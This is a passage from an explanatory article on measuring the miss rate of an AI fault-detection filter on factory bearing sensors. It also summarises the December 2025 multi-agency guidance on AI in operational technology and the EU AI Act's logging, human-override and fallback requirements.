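Maintenance records eventually provide the best evidence about faults that happened. The factory has about one fault a day, or about 365 a year. If technicians record every damaged bearing and find that 18 of them never triggered an alert, the estimated miss rate is 4.9%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. No affordable random audit would be nearly as precise. The stored raw data from those 18 bearings would also make good test cases for the next model.

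These records arrive late, often after the damage is done, and may miss brief events. They can also make the filter look better than it is. If technicians open only the machines that raised an alarm, they will never find a missed fault unless the machine breaks down. Inspecting a few randomly chosen silent machines during planned shutdowns would help correct this.

### What official guidance and the law require

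On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The advice is voluntary and covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers and software that control physical equipment, in power plants, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

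The agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can overlook critical safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They want companies to know how many false alarms and misses to expect, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Operators should also practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

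The agencies advise companies to log the inputs and outputs of AI components so that investigators can trace decisions later. Their example is a maintenance system that logs all its operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. That is practical for software in a control room, but sending every input from the factory's sensors to a central log would mean transmitting all 1.7 terabytes a day, which the filter is meant to avoid. Local storage and random samples are a reasonable compromise, though the guidance doesn't specify how to treat readings that a sensor discards at the source.

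The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, and say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise companies to set performance limits at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. For a sensor network, the simplest fallback would be a fixed threshold on each node that keeps working if the learned model fails.

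The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some similar measures for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that only helps an ordinary factory schedule bearing replacements would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their working lives, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. People must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Systems must also cope with errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

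Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates that apply depend on whether that delay became law. Either way, the logging duty covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and it doesn't expressly require a sensor to keep the raw readings it rejects.
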